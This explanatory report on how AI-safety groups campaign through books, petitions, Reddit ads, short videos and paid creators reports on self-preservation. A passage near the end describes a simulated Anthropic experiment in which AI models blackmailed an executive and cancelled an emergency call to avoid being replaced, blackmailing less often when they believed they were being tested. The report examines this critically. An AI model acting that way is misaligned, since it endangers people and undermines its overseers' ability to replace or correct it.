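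ControlAI's MicroCommit scheme asks supporters to spend five minutes a week on a small task, according to the group's *How You Can Help*. The group also has online tools that let people email, write to or call their elected representatives in one to three minutes. Keeping the tasks short is a sensible response to the problem Muehlhauser described, since people are more likely to finish a task they can do as soon as they read about it.

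ControlAI has not published how many people joined MicroCommit or how many tasks they completed, but it has published figures for its contact tools. Between December 2024 and January 2026, over 30,000 people used them to send more than 160,000 messages to US and British lawmakers (ControlAI, 2026). That is about five messages per person, but not necessarily five visits, because an American who writes to both senators and a representative in one afternoon sends three messages. The number of people is therefore a better measure of support than the number of messages, and the number who returned in a later month would show whether supporters had formed a habit of contacting lawmakers.

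If a group asked all its members to upvote the same Reddit post as their weekly task, that would be vote brigading, which breaks Reddit's rules even if each vote took only five seconds. Asking them to write to a representative doesn't raise this problem, because representatives have channels for hearing from constituents.

### The drive for a bestseller

The campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-documented recent case, because MIRI explained what it wanted from supporters and why. The book came out in the United States on 16 September 2025. MIRI asked for pre-orders four months earlier, in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025). Pre-orders count as first-week sales, which decide a book's place on the bestseller lists. Soares added in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that orders placed before the first and second printings, in mid-June and mid-July, would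 influence how many copies the publisher printed. That would affect how many copies shops had in stock and how prominently they displayed them.

MIRI told supporters that 10,000 pre-orders would probably put the book on the bestseller list, that 20,000 almost certainly would, and that 50,000 would make it "the talk of the town". Soares was slightly more cautious, saying 10,000 would give it a good chance, depending on the competition. He thought the numbers were low enough for each order to make a difference. He also offered to coordinate with people who had large audiences so that they would post when the publicists thought best. A MIRI employee made a further, personal appeal in August, *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

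Both announcements discouraged bulk buying. MIRI wrote that bulk orders did not help, though a few copies as gifts for friends were welcome. A footnote to Soares's post originally warned that bulk pre-orders would hurt. One reader who had ordered ten copies, partly to give away, decided to cancel after someone pointed out the footnote. Another reader guessed that gifts were fine and that the list's compilers just filtered out large orders, but nobody could be sure, because the compilers keep their methods secret. The footnote was later softened. A campaign that makes this kind of appeal needs a clear answer ready about how much is too much, because its most enthusiastic supporters are the most likely to overdo it.

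On publication day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) asked supporters to buy the book that week, read it, and review it on Amazon, Goodreads and elsewhere. It also invited them to make videos and write essays about the book's ideas, and told them not to worry about having a polished publicity strategy. It did not ask for favourable ratings, and said MIRI did not expect everyone to agree with every claim.

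The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book non-fiction and number 8 for hardcover non-fiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI had therefore achieved the aim it gave its supporters, but it is much less clear how much they contributed. Before publication, a LessWrong reader, citing a question-and-answer session, put pre-orders at about 5,000, half of MIRI's lowest threshold. No final count or sales total seems to be public. The launch also had a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, an excerpt in *The Atlantic* and appearances on popular podcasts, any of which could have sold thousands of copies.

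In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi recorded the book's average ratings soon after publication as 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Its Apple Books page shows 4.7 from 78 ratings. These figures are weak evidence of what ordinary readers thought, even if every reviewer was sincere. If 100 ordinary readers would give a book an average of 4.0, and 50 supporters answer an appeal and each give it 5, the average rises to 4.33. People who buy a book with this title are also more likely than most to agree with it, with or without an appeal.

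### What the sites allow

Reddit and Hacker News have the strictest rules, because votes decide what their users see. Reddit prohibits vote manipulation, which includes asking people to vote a post up or down, joining a group that votes together, and voting from more than one account. Hacker News tells users not to solicit upvotes, comments or submissions, because people are supposed to vote for things they came across and found interesting. The Singularity Institute's request that supporters submit its Philanthroper fundraiser to news sites would break this rule.

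YouTube lets creators ask viewers to like, comment, share and subscribe. Its rules target fake engagement, such as views from automated accounts or paid likes. 80,000 Hours' request is therefore normal on YouTube, though the same request about a Hacker News post would break that site's rules.

Amazon accepts reviews from people who received a free copy if the giver did not require a review or try to influence it. It rejects paid reviews, and reviews by anyone with a financial interest in the book or a close personal relationship with its author. Goodreads asks reviewers to disclose free copies. MIRI's appeal itself fits these rules, but it went to a community that MIRI describes as friends and allies, and did not mention that some of them should not review the book on Amazon. MIRI also said it might give free copies to reading groups, which is fine if it expects no review in return.

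Some voting sites allow campaigning. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Product Hunt, where people vote on new products, encourages users to seek support. Rules change, so campaigners should read the current ones before sending an appeal.

The table applies the rules to four kinds of request. "Yes" means that the site generally allows it.

| Request | Reddit | Hacker News | YouTube | Amazon and Goodreads |
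|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a link, with no request | Yes, unless it becomes spam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asking for honest comments or reviews | Usually, but sending a crowd into another community's thread may count as interference | No | Yes | Yes, with Amazon's limits on friends, family and payment |
| Asking for upvotes, likes or high ratings | No | No | Yes, for likes | No, if it puts pressure on what reviewers write |
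| Using several accounts to vote or rate | No | No | No | No |

The most detailed guidance on the middle two rows comes from the moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum, where 80,000 Hours posted its appeal. They wrote it because they kept finding people who had shared their organisation's post on Slack and asked colleagues to upvote it, or who had seen criticism of a friend and asked a group to vote it down.

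The moderators are happy for people to share a post and explain what they like about it. Adding "upvote the post if you like it" is "iffy, but mostly ok", because some people will vote without reading. The rules forbid telling everyone to upvote. They also forbid asking people to downvote criticism of your own work, even if you ask only those who think it deserves less attention, because a few coordinated downvotes can hide a post. The moderators consider it worst to ask for votes during a call, when the person asking may be able to see who complied.

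They also treat a request from a manager as more serious than one from a colleague. Staff may feel that they have to obey, even if the manager meant a chat message only as a hint. The moderators suggested asking whether an employee would think that you expected them to vote.

One reader had seen well-meaning people ask for upvotes on Slack and had said nothing. Another had recently voted for a post more to support friends and colleagues than on its merits. A third worried about the opposite mistake, that people might stop voting on anything a friend had sent them, which would also keep honest opinions out of the score. The moderators' rule allows for this by letting someone who follows a friend's link, reads the post and likes it upvote it.

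One critic objected that the forum already gives some people more influence than others. When the guidance came out, a "strong" vote from one of the most established users counted for eight points, and one from a fairly new user counted for two. The critic thought this made the score a popularity contest even without brigading. A defender replied that experienced users were better judges of what the forum's readers would find useful. Either way, unequal votes make brigading by insiders more powerful. Ten senior colleagues casting strong votes could add 80 points to a post, as many as 40 fairly new users could.

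### What it costs to break the rules

The forum's moderators warn that they may ban people for brigading. Reddit can suspend accounts, and it banned links to Quickmeme from the whole site after the vote-rigging allegations. Hacker News penalises posts, accounts and entire websites, so one supporter's message could harm everything a campaign publishes on the same website. YouTube can remove fake engagement and close channels. Amazon can delete reviews and suspend the reviewers, and Goodreads can temporarily stop people from rating a book that attracts a suspicious burst of reviews.

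A campaign can also suffer if its requests for votes become public, even if the site imposes no penalty. The Digg Patriots' emails leaked, and a message in a group chat with hundreds of members is no safer. For groups whose argument depends on trust, a screenshot of staff arranging votes could do more damage than a failed post, and it would help anyone who wants to portray real concern about AI as astroturfing.

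Asking supporters to vote also makes a post's score less informative to the campaign. The score is useful because it comes from people who had no reason to be kind. If 25 of a post's 30 upvotes come from colleagues, the campaign knows what only five strangers thought, and it may not know which five. Early votes tend to attract more votes, so even the later, genuine ones no longer show how the post would have done without help. Other users are also worse off, because a front page has a fixed number of places and a post lifted by arranged votes takes one from a post that readers chose.

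Sharing a link breaks no rule, but it has a milder version of the same problem, because friends respond more favorably than the public. A campaigner who wants to know what strangers think should leave some posts unannounced and compare their results with those of the posts that supporters were told about.

### Buying a place on Reddit

Reddit sells advertisements that appear among ordinary posts and are labeled as paid, so a campaign can buy attention there without asking anyone to vote. Users can vote and comment on many of these advertisements, and the rules against arranged votes still apply.

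The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a small American non-profit, uses advertisements on Reddit to warn the public about AI. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, which the Fund published with its partner AIGSI, reports that about 5% of people click on its long text advertisements, and up to 11% in some cases. Three-quarters of the votes on them are upvotes. Clicks cost as little as $0.10 and always less than $0.50, so $1,000 would buy more than 2,000 clicks, and up to 10,000.

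The Fund compares its 5% with a Reddit benchmark of 0.2% to 0.6%, for which it gives no source, and describes its results as more than ten times better. If the benchmark is accurate, 5% is 8 to 25 times higher. But AI Safety and Governance Fund's *AI could end humanity* attributes the 5% to the best of the Fund's advertisements, and a fair comparison would compare their average with Reddit's. The Fund has not published how much it spent, how many advertisements it ran or how many people saw them.

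The upvote ratio is also hard to interpret without the number of votes, since 75% could come from four votes or 4,000. Most people who see an advertisement never vote on it, and those who do may feel unusually strongly. Still, if the Fund is right that most advertisements on Reddit get more downvotes than upvotes, the ratio suggests that these advertisements annoyed voters less than advertising usually does.

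The Fund also reports a "share rate" of 5% to 6%, but does not explain whether this is a percentage of the people who saw the advertisements or of those who clicked on them. If it is a percentage of everyone who saw them, people shared the advertisements at least as often as they clicked on them, which would be odd.

None of these figures shows that anyone changed their mind. People click because they are curious, alarmed or amused, and on a long text advertisement a click may only open the rest of the text. The Fund believes from the comments that it is convincing people, but commenters are a small and unusual group. It has also asked users of its chatbot how far they were persuaded, which is separate evidence.

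Better evidence would not cost much. The Fund could run its advertisements alongside one on another subject, with the same budget and audience settings, and publish all the results, including the failures. That would show whether its writing about AI attracts more interest than an ordinary advertisement. To learn whether it persuades anyone, the Fund would have to survey people who saw the advertisements and similar people who did not.

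## Making a video that spreads

YouTube and TikTok recommend videos separately to each viewer, whereas Hacker News has a shared front page. A video spreads for as long as the recommender keeps finding people who would rather watch it than something else. Campaigners cannot control the recommendations, but they can decide what goes into the video, from its subject to its final request.

### How a recommender tests a new video

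YouTube sorts the evidence about a video into three groups. Appeal is whether people choose or ignore the video when they see it, engagement is whether they keep watching, and satisfaction is whether they enjoyed it. YouTube judges satisfaction by likes and by surveys it shows some viewers afterwards. It tells creators that likes and dislikes matter only "somewhat" and are among the hundreds of signals it considers. Supporters who like a video on request may therefore be adding to one of the weaker signals.

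TikTok describes a similar process. A new video first has to pass moderation. For each user, the software then predicts how likely that person is to finish the video, like it, share it, comment on it or skip it, and combines the predictions into one score. The highest-scoring videos go into the user's feed, though the software replaces some that are too similar to each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that TikTok judges each video more or less independently and gives relatively little weight to how many followers its creator has. An unknown campaigner therefore has a better chance there than on a platform that favours established accounts.

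A new video has no record to base these predictions on, so platforms try it out. TikTok shows a new clip to a small group of users, Tech Brew (2020) reported. YouTube receives millions of uploads a day. *Online Matching* (2023), which describes experiments on one of YouTube's main recommendation pages, reports that traditional recommenders had limited ability to find good new videos quickly.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by Google researchers, gives the most detailed published account of such a trial, run on a short-video platform with billions of users. The researchers reserved some places for new or little-watched videos, and offered each user videos similar to those the person had watched before. Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it lost access to the reserved places and had to spread without them. The researchers split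 both the users and the videos into two groups, so that a video helped by the trial could not appear in the comparison group. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached 10,000 positive responses in the trial group than in the comparison group, and the increase was about the same at 10 million. Ordinary ranking had evidently been missing videos that could become very popular.

The choice of test audience matters too. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to stop the software from trying out videos on the wrong people. The filter estimates the share of viewers a video has satisfied so far. It then withholds the video from anyone whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below that share:

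predicted chance < average satisfaction − 2 × standard deviation

Suppose a video satisfies 60 of its first 100 viewers. If the software starts with no assumption about the video's quality, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 5 percentage points, so the filter excludes people whose predicted chance of being satisfied is below about 50%. If the rate holds for 400 viewers, the standard deviation halves and the cut-off rises to about 55%. In a live test, the filter cut trial showings by 20%, yet the pool of videos ready for general recommendation grew by 10%. A technical talk on AI control that pleases engineers and bores everyone else could do well under this system until there were no more engineers to show it to.

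*SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes another way of choosing the first viewers, which Meta has tried. The system showed new videos to the creator's own social connections, then to people whose past behaviour resembled that of the connections who responded. This increased the distribution of new videos by 36% without lowering the rate at which viewers engaged with them. If a campaigner's friends all work on AI safety, a system like this may start by showing the video to them and to people like them.

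A platform could also distribute videos in fixed stages. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a platform that shows each video about 100 times, shows those that hold viewers' attention about 500 times, and then releases the successful ones widely. These numbers are the modellers' own and aren't evidence of TikTok's or YouTube's actual thresholds.

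Some factors that people often worry about seem to matter less. YouTube tells creators that publication time is not known to affect a video's long-term performance, that tags are unimportant, and that it found no link between how often channels upload and how fast their views grow. A video that fails does not in itself count against the next one. A campaign can therefore publish rarely and take risks.

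### Subject

The team behind AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' channel, looks for stories it can attach technical points to. Its first video retold the *AI 2027* scenario. The second was about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. The team had expected the *AI 2027* video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it had 8.9 million by December 2025.

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
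|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Likes per 100 views | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 views | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| New subscribers per 100 views | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Views from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Production time | about 9 weeks | about 11 weeks |

The *AI 2027* video had been out three months longer, but that explains little of its lead, because daily views of both videos had fallen a long way by then. Even after the MechaHitler video came out, the *AI 2027* video got more views on most days.

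The team suspected that people were less inclined to share the MechaHitler video. The figures for outside traffic support this, but they explain only a small part of the gap in views. Links from outside YouTube brought the *AI 2027* video about 356,000 views and the MechaHitler video about 30,000, a difference of 326,000 out of a total gap of 6.2 million. Most of the rest must have come from within YouTube, although early sharing could have helped the recommender find the right viewers. Hank Green, a science presenter with a huge following, told his audience to watch the MechaHitler video twice, but the team could see no obvious rise in its views.

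The less popular video did better on likes, comments and share watched. It also had a higher click-through rate, the share of people who clicked after seeing its title and thumbnail. A wider and less interested audience might have lowered the *AI 2027* video's averages, but its click-through rate rose over time. The *AI 2027* video got over three times as many views despite its lower click-through rate, so YouTube must have shown its title to far more people. Good averages among the people who see a video therefore don't guarantee it a large audience.

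YouTube advises creators to build a specialised subject around a problem everyone has. Its example is titling a video on the economics of the coffee market "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?" For AI risk, the obvious equivalent is jobs, but a video about jobs may teach viewers nothing about extinction.

### Story or explanation

The best-known story film about the dangers of AI is *Slaughterbots*, from November 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had been trying to warn officials about autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. He told Crowder (2017) that a very senior US defence official had assured him there was no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried that anyone could launch killer drones by the thousand, because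 they need no pilots, and that this would make them weapons of mass destruction. He thought that if the official had misunderstood, probably everyone else had too.

Russell wrote a one-page outline for a short film. A production company turned it into a script that kept little of the original, and FLI paid for the production. The company had the idea of opening with the head of an invented arms firm demonstrating a tiny drone on stage to a live audience. The drone recognises a face, dodges, and blows open the skull of a dummy. Assassinations and terrorist attacks follow. The drones are entirely computer graphics. At the end, Russell appears and says that people can still prevent this future. The film lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds.

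Campaigners showed the film that month in Geneva, where governments were holding their first formal talks on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the talks, told reporters that robots were not taking over the world and that humans were still in charge, and warned against dramatising the issue. He was responding to the idea of a Skynet-style robot takeover, the misunderstanding Russell had made the film to correct. The governments agreed to continue talking. Russell called this satisfactory progress, but thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not.

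The film did much better with the public. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017), a notice from Russell's research centre, mentions coverage in *The Guardian* and discussion at think tanks. Early counts gave the film about two million YouTube views. Four years later, the Future of Life Institute claimed over 70 million views in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021).

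Both figures could be right. The larger one covers four more years and includes outlets besides YouTube, and some social networks count a view after a few seconds. But FLI gave no breakdown by platform, so outsiders cannot tell how many people saw more than the opening. The YouTube count alone is the better figure for comparing *Slaughterbots* with another YouTube video.

FLI acknowledged that some critics had called the scenario unrealistic. Russell replied that all the parts existed, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the weapons in less than two years. In the film, the head of the arms firm boasts that nothing can stop his drones. When Crowder asked whether this was salesmanship, Russell said that of course the man would say so, but that he himself knew of no effective defence. Fiction is useful to campaigners partly because a character can state flatly what a scientist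 would have to qualify.

AI in Context also credits storytelling for the success of its *AI 2027* video, because viewers wanted to know what happened next. It says its MechaHitler video trailed off in the second half and had a weaker emotional climax. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, has moved from AI industry news to stories about how AI might take over. He told creators in Berkeley that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

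The objection to telling a story is that a viewer can follow every step without learning how likely any of them is. One critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the *AI 2027* video made no argument, and thought the MechaHitler video was better in this respect. Another wanted the *AI 2027* video to make clear that the scenario depended heavily on its authors' guesses. About 97% of the people who rated the video on YouTube liked it, but that is evidence only that they enjoyed it. The video could have included a sentence or two about the authors' uncertainty with very little loss.

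### Presenter and production

Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents both AI in Context videos. The team values his charm, but also his understanding of the subject and the opinions he has formed about it. Some viewers found him so polished that they joked he was AI-generated. Because he presented both videos, comparing them can't show how much he contributed.

The cinematic look was partly an accident. The team had planned something closer to an ordinary explainer, but its producer and editor, Phoebe Brooks, came from film. For each video, the team spent three or four weeks on the script, about three days filming with a hired crew, and over a month editing. Colleagues could leave more than 200 comments in a single round of editing. For the MechaHitler video, the team hired an industrial studio in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought many props, some of which it later judged unnecessary.

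Writing was the bottleneck. The team changed both scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voice-overs. It decided to hire writers and allow much more writing time for its third video. Another campaign could finish the script before it books a studio.

A presenter can also bring an audience that campaign groups don't normally reach. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT and attended the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her viewers are women, many of them from the African diaspora. She talks about AI mainly in terms of work. A campaign group that gave her a script about runaway superintelligence might reach those viewers only once.

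### Length

YouTube considers both how many minutes people watch and what share of the video they get through. The share matters more for short videos, and the minutes matter more for long ones. A half-hour film can therefore succeed even if people leave after ten minutes, but a one-minute clip probably won't if they leave after 20 seconds.

This helps to interpret the 29% and 35% in the table. The charity's earlier videos about the world's most pressing problems are a better comparison than the benchmark the AI in Context team got from the chatbot Claude. Viewers had watched 23% of the earlier video on AI and 35% of the one on biosecurity, whereas Claude's answer was that 40% to 50% was "solid", which the team itself thought too high. Average viewing time was almost the same for the two new videos, at a little over nine minutes each (total time watched divided by views), which is longer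 than the whole of *Slaughterbots*.

A video's length should suit what it has to explain. *Slaughterbots* needed less than eight minutes because the danger it warns of can be shown on screen. Loss of control over AI is harder to film, so a video explaining why a machine would resist its makers may need half an hour.

### Title and thumbnail

More people see a video's title and thumbnail (the small picture beside the title) than ever watch the video. AI in Context changes both repeatedly, which it considers "crucial", and it now tries to launch on a Wednesday so that staff have the rest of the week to adjust them. It found that dramatic words such as "dark reign" did not necessarily do better.

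YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains how creators can test up to three versions of a video's title or thumbnail at once. YouTube shows each version to some of the viewers for up to two weeks, then picks the one that produces the most watch time rather than the most clicks, because a misleading title can attract people who leave at once. This helps campaigners avoid some exaggerated titles, but a false title can still win if the people it attracts enjoy the video.

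Spartz's most successful retitling shows the problem. His video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which chatbots resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then found a further detail in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". By his account, the video then got 10 million views. The sudden recovery suggests that the new title helped, but he didn't test both titles at once, so we can't be sure how much of the rise it caused.

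*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic placed 16 AI models in simulated companies, where each handled email. No one was in real danger. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 96% of the time. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time.

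So the word "murder" has a basis. Salib, a law professor, uses it too, but his article's summary begins "In recent simulations". The researchers had deliberately narrowed the models' choices. Some of the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and without those emails many models would probably have tried persuasion first. Anthropic also raised the possibility that the models could tell the scenario was artificial.

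The video seems to have described the experiment more carefully than its title did. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown* lists the references for what appears to be the same video under an earlier title. Sixteen seconds in, the narrator claims that an AI "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee". But at 39 seconds he calls the experiment a "sting operation", and near the ten-minute mark he reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it believed it was in a test (6.5%) than when it believed the situation was real (55%). The earlier title was also inaccurate, because the target was an invented executive, not a researcher.

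Viewers had to watch for 40 seconds to learn that the murder was staged. If one in 20 people who see a title click on it, 10 million views mean the title was shown about 200 million times, so most people who saw the word "murder" would never have heard the correction.

Spartz could reply that Anthropic wanted the result to be striking, but designing a vivid test is different from leaving out that it was a test. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Yet when Anthropic's own staff later summarized the research in one sentence, in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), they included the word "fictional".

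YouTube's rules are of limited help. YouTube tells creators to avoid sensational titles that misrepresent a video, and warns that violent content may reach fewer people, but the murder title evidently did not stop this video from spreading. AI in Context's MechaHitler video had enough votes for YouTube's "hype" leaderboard but did not appear on it. The team wondered whether the subject had counted against it, but saw nothing else unusual in the figures.

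Titles also go out of date. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on Anthropic's test for this behaviour. Someone who comes across the video today could easily think it describes current models, though the scores don't prove that those models would behave well everywhere.

A campaign that wants both reach and accuracy could test the title "AI chose murder to avoid shutdown" against "In a simulation, AI chose murder to avoid shutdown". If the second title lost, the campaign would know how much watch time it would give up by using it. The difference might be small, and critics would find it harder to use a screenshot of the title as evidence that the campaign is misleading.

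### Call to action

The first *Slaughterbots* ended with a general appeal to prevent the future it showed. The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, had a more definite purpose. FLI released it on 30 November 2021, shortly before governments met in Geneva to review the same weapons convention. The film, by the production company Space Film & VFX, depicts a world in which any group that wants to attack a population can get the weapons. It also presents a solution based on the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, asked FLI's subscribers to sign an Amnesty International petition before the meeting, which gave viewers a specific way to appeal to a government and a deadline for doing so.

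AI in Context has found this harder because it has not settled what it wants viewers to do. Someone from Animal Charity Evaluators suggested working backwards from the aim. If the team wants public discussion, it could ask viewers to post their worries in the comments. If it wants them to contact their representatives, the whole video may need to prepare them for that request. The team agreed that it had no final measure of success and called this its biggest open question.

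### Short clips

Michaël Trazzi, who had directed a documentary about a California AI safety bill, took a cheaper approach. In July 2025 he began posting daily clips from other people's interviews on TikTok and YouTube. He spent five or six hours a day looking for good passages and another two or three editing, then posted only the best one to three clips. In his first four weeks he got 1.3 million views. On Manifund, a website where people publicly ask for donations, he forecast another 6.5 to 10 million by the end of the year. He got five million of those in the next four weeks.

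A few clips brought most of the views. One of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicting rapid automation and AI that improves itself got 1.2 million, almost half the total for its fortnight. One of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, explaining that conversations with ChatGPT might not stay private in a lawsuit got 600,000, though that subject has little to do with AI risk. A clip about the blackmail experiment got 176,000, and one of Eliezer Yudkowsky on why building superintelligence would kill everyone got 68,000.

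One donor pointed out that some of the most popular clips hardly touched on AI safety and that none had a call to action. Trazzi argued that people usually need to encounter an idea several times before they act, and that a clip about privacy may make them receptive to a clip about extinction. This is plausible, since the recommender tends to show people more of what they have watched. But his totals can't confirm it, because five million views could come from five million people who each saw one clip or from half a million who each saw ten.

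Trazzi had justified the project partly as a way to reach younger people, who get their information from TikTok and might go on to work in AI safety. But his viewers were mostly over 24, often over 34, and lived in rich countries such as the United States. He had named Alice Blair, who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work at the Center for AI Safety, as an example of the people he hoped to reach. She replied that she had never used TikTok and had been reading LessWrong long before she heard of TikTok. She suspected that many of the most driven people avoid such apps altogether. Another reader suggested that Trazzi aim for broad public awareness instead. His audience suits that goal better, because American adults over 34 can vote and mostly do.

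## Paying creators and disclosing it

Trazzi and the AI in Context team each had to build an audience for a new channel. A campaign can instead pay a creator who already has one, and ControlAI has tried both approaches. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, received 1.8 million.

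That comparison makes sponsorship look too favorable, because a campaign's own channel can do much better than ControlAI's, as AI in Context showed. But AI in Context expected its first video to get 50,000 views at most, whereas a sponsor can look up a creator's usual audience before paying. The sponsor normally gives up some control over the script, though how much depends on the arrangement.

### Sponsored episodes

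ControlAI paid for videos about its own cause, whereas in an ordinary sponsorship the creator chooses the subject and interrupts the video with an advertisement for something else. The SciShow episode *We've Lost Control of AI* warned of catastrophe and ended with Hank Green recommending ControlAI. Its description encouraged viewers to sign up for the group's tools for contacting politicians. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay on fromjason.xyz, objects that the video itself was the advertisement.

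There seems to be no public account of who approved the script. Green read out the 2023 statement on AI risk almost word for word but left out "extinction". The video's description left it out too, although the ControlAI page it linked to used the word three times. According to the essay, the aim was probably to worry viewers just enough to make them click. But SciShow is at least as likely to have toned down its sponsor's message, which would mean the creator had real control over the script.

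The essay also accuses Green of confusing two documents when he said that Nobel Prize winners had signed the statement. He was right, since Nobel Prize winners Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it. Hostile critics will check a sponsored video about a disputed subject in this way, so the sponsor and creator both need the script to be accurate.

ControlAI also approached Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. He looked into the group, disliked what he found and made a video attacking the SciShow episode. Campaigners should assume that any creator who turns them down may talk about the offer in public.

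### An offer with a finished script

On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, published a video about being offered money to say that AI will kill us. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI?", recounts what she said. A lobbying firm offered her a high fee but would not reveal who was paying. The prewritten script specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look. She had little room to change it, and she refused the offer.

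The firm did not name its funder, so nobody can trace the offer from this account to FLI, ControlAI or any other group. Hossenfelder also said that other people pay creators to promote optimism about technology, and that most deals of both kinds stay secret. Her experience is good evidence that such offers exist, but not of how common they are.

The practice is well documented in American elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a report reprinted from The New York Times, describes emails in which a marketing agency asked Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, for videos about the cost of living. When Boyle asked who was paying, the agency named a political group but told her that her posts would not mention the group or carry a paid-partnership label. Boyle was put off. The group said that the email merely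 explained the election rules and that it had followed them.

### Grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funds projects that creators propose themselves through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. It suggests explainer series, daily AI news on TikTok, newsletters and podcasts, and prefers people who already have a following and would make AI safety a regular part of their output. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, FLI had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. FLI has not published a newer total. It now warns applicants that reviews are taking longer than normal.

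Creators who receive FLI grants write their own scripts, so FLI influences the videos mostly by choosing whom to fund. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos about the AI industry's race to replace people, harm and incidents caused by advanced systems, and loss of control. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to apply, so FLI can expect sympathetic videos without editing the scripts.

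### Fellowships

The Frame Fellowship funds creators themselves as well as their projects. Manifund, Mox and a group called Explainable organise it, and ControlAI is one of the partners. Mox had planned a three-month programme for 20 creators. A listing for the first round, *The Frame Fellowship*, advertised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. At least one successful applicant still asked for donations on Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and basic living costs.

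Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. The fellows produced over 260 pieces in eight weeks, with an estimated seven million views, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by one of Frame's founders. That averages about 27,000 views per piece, though a few hits may account for most of the views. The founder had earlier run creator campaigns with AI safety groups, one of which got more than 2.5 million views from five creators.

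Frame's 60% quota for content about AI's effects on society left fellows free to decide what to say on the subject. The prospect of later funding or contracts may have influenced them more than the quota did. After the fellowship, 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) received funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and other groups. A fellow who hopes for such support has a reason to please the groups that provide it, even if nobody asks for a change to a script.

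The second round, for 14 fellows, ran for ten weeks until 15 November 2026. *Meet the Fellows* shows that several were to work with specific organisations. One would turn the Center for AI Safety's research into videos for the public, and another would help the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicise its stories about AI companies. These jobs are closer to press work than to independent commentary, and viewers would need to know about the organisations to judge the result.

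Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026 that MIRI partly funded, had the loosest rules. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reported that nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free on condition that they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject. The organisers banned only needless cruelty and careless misinformation, and kept telling fellows that they did not have to mention AI. One fellow's video debunking false claims about how much water data centres use got more than six million views. That choice of subject suggests that the group wasn't only trying to turn people against AI companies.

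Yet Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and did not find one that argued against taking extinction seriously. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make such a video, but admitted that fellows who thought the organisers were cool would have some incentive to agree with them. The organisers had also picked the fellows, so many may have agreed with them from the start.

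The camp also hoped to befriend people who might become famous. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI. A creator who promotes a campaign in 2028 because it housed them in 2026 may not be paid for that video and may see nothing to disclose. The old favour could still affect what they say, so a careful creator would mention it.

### Advice to established creators

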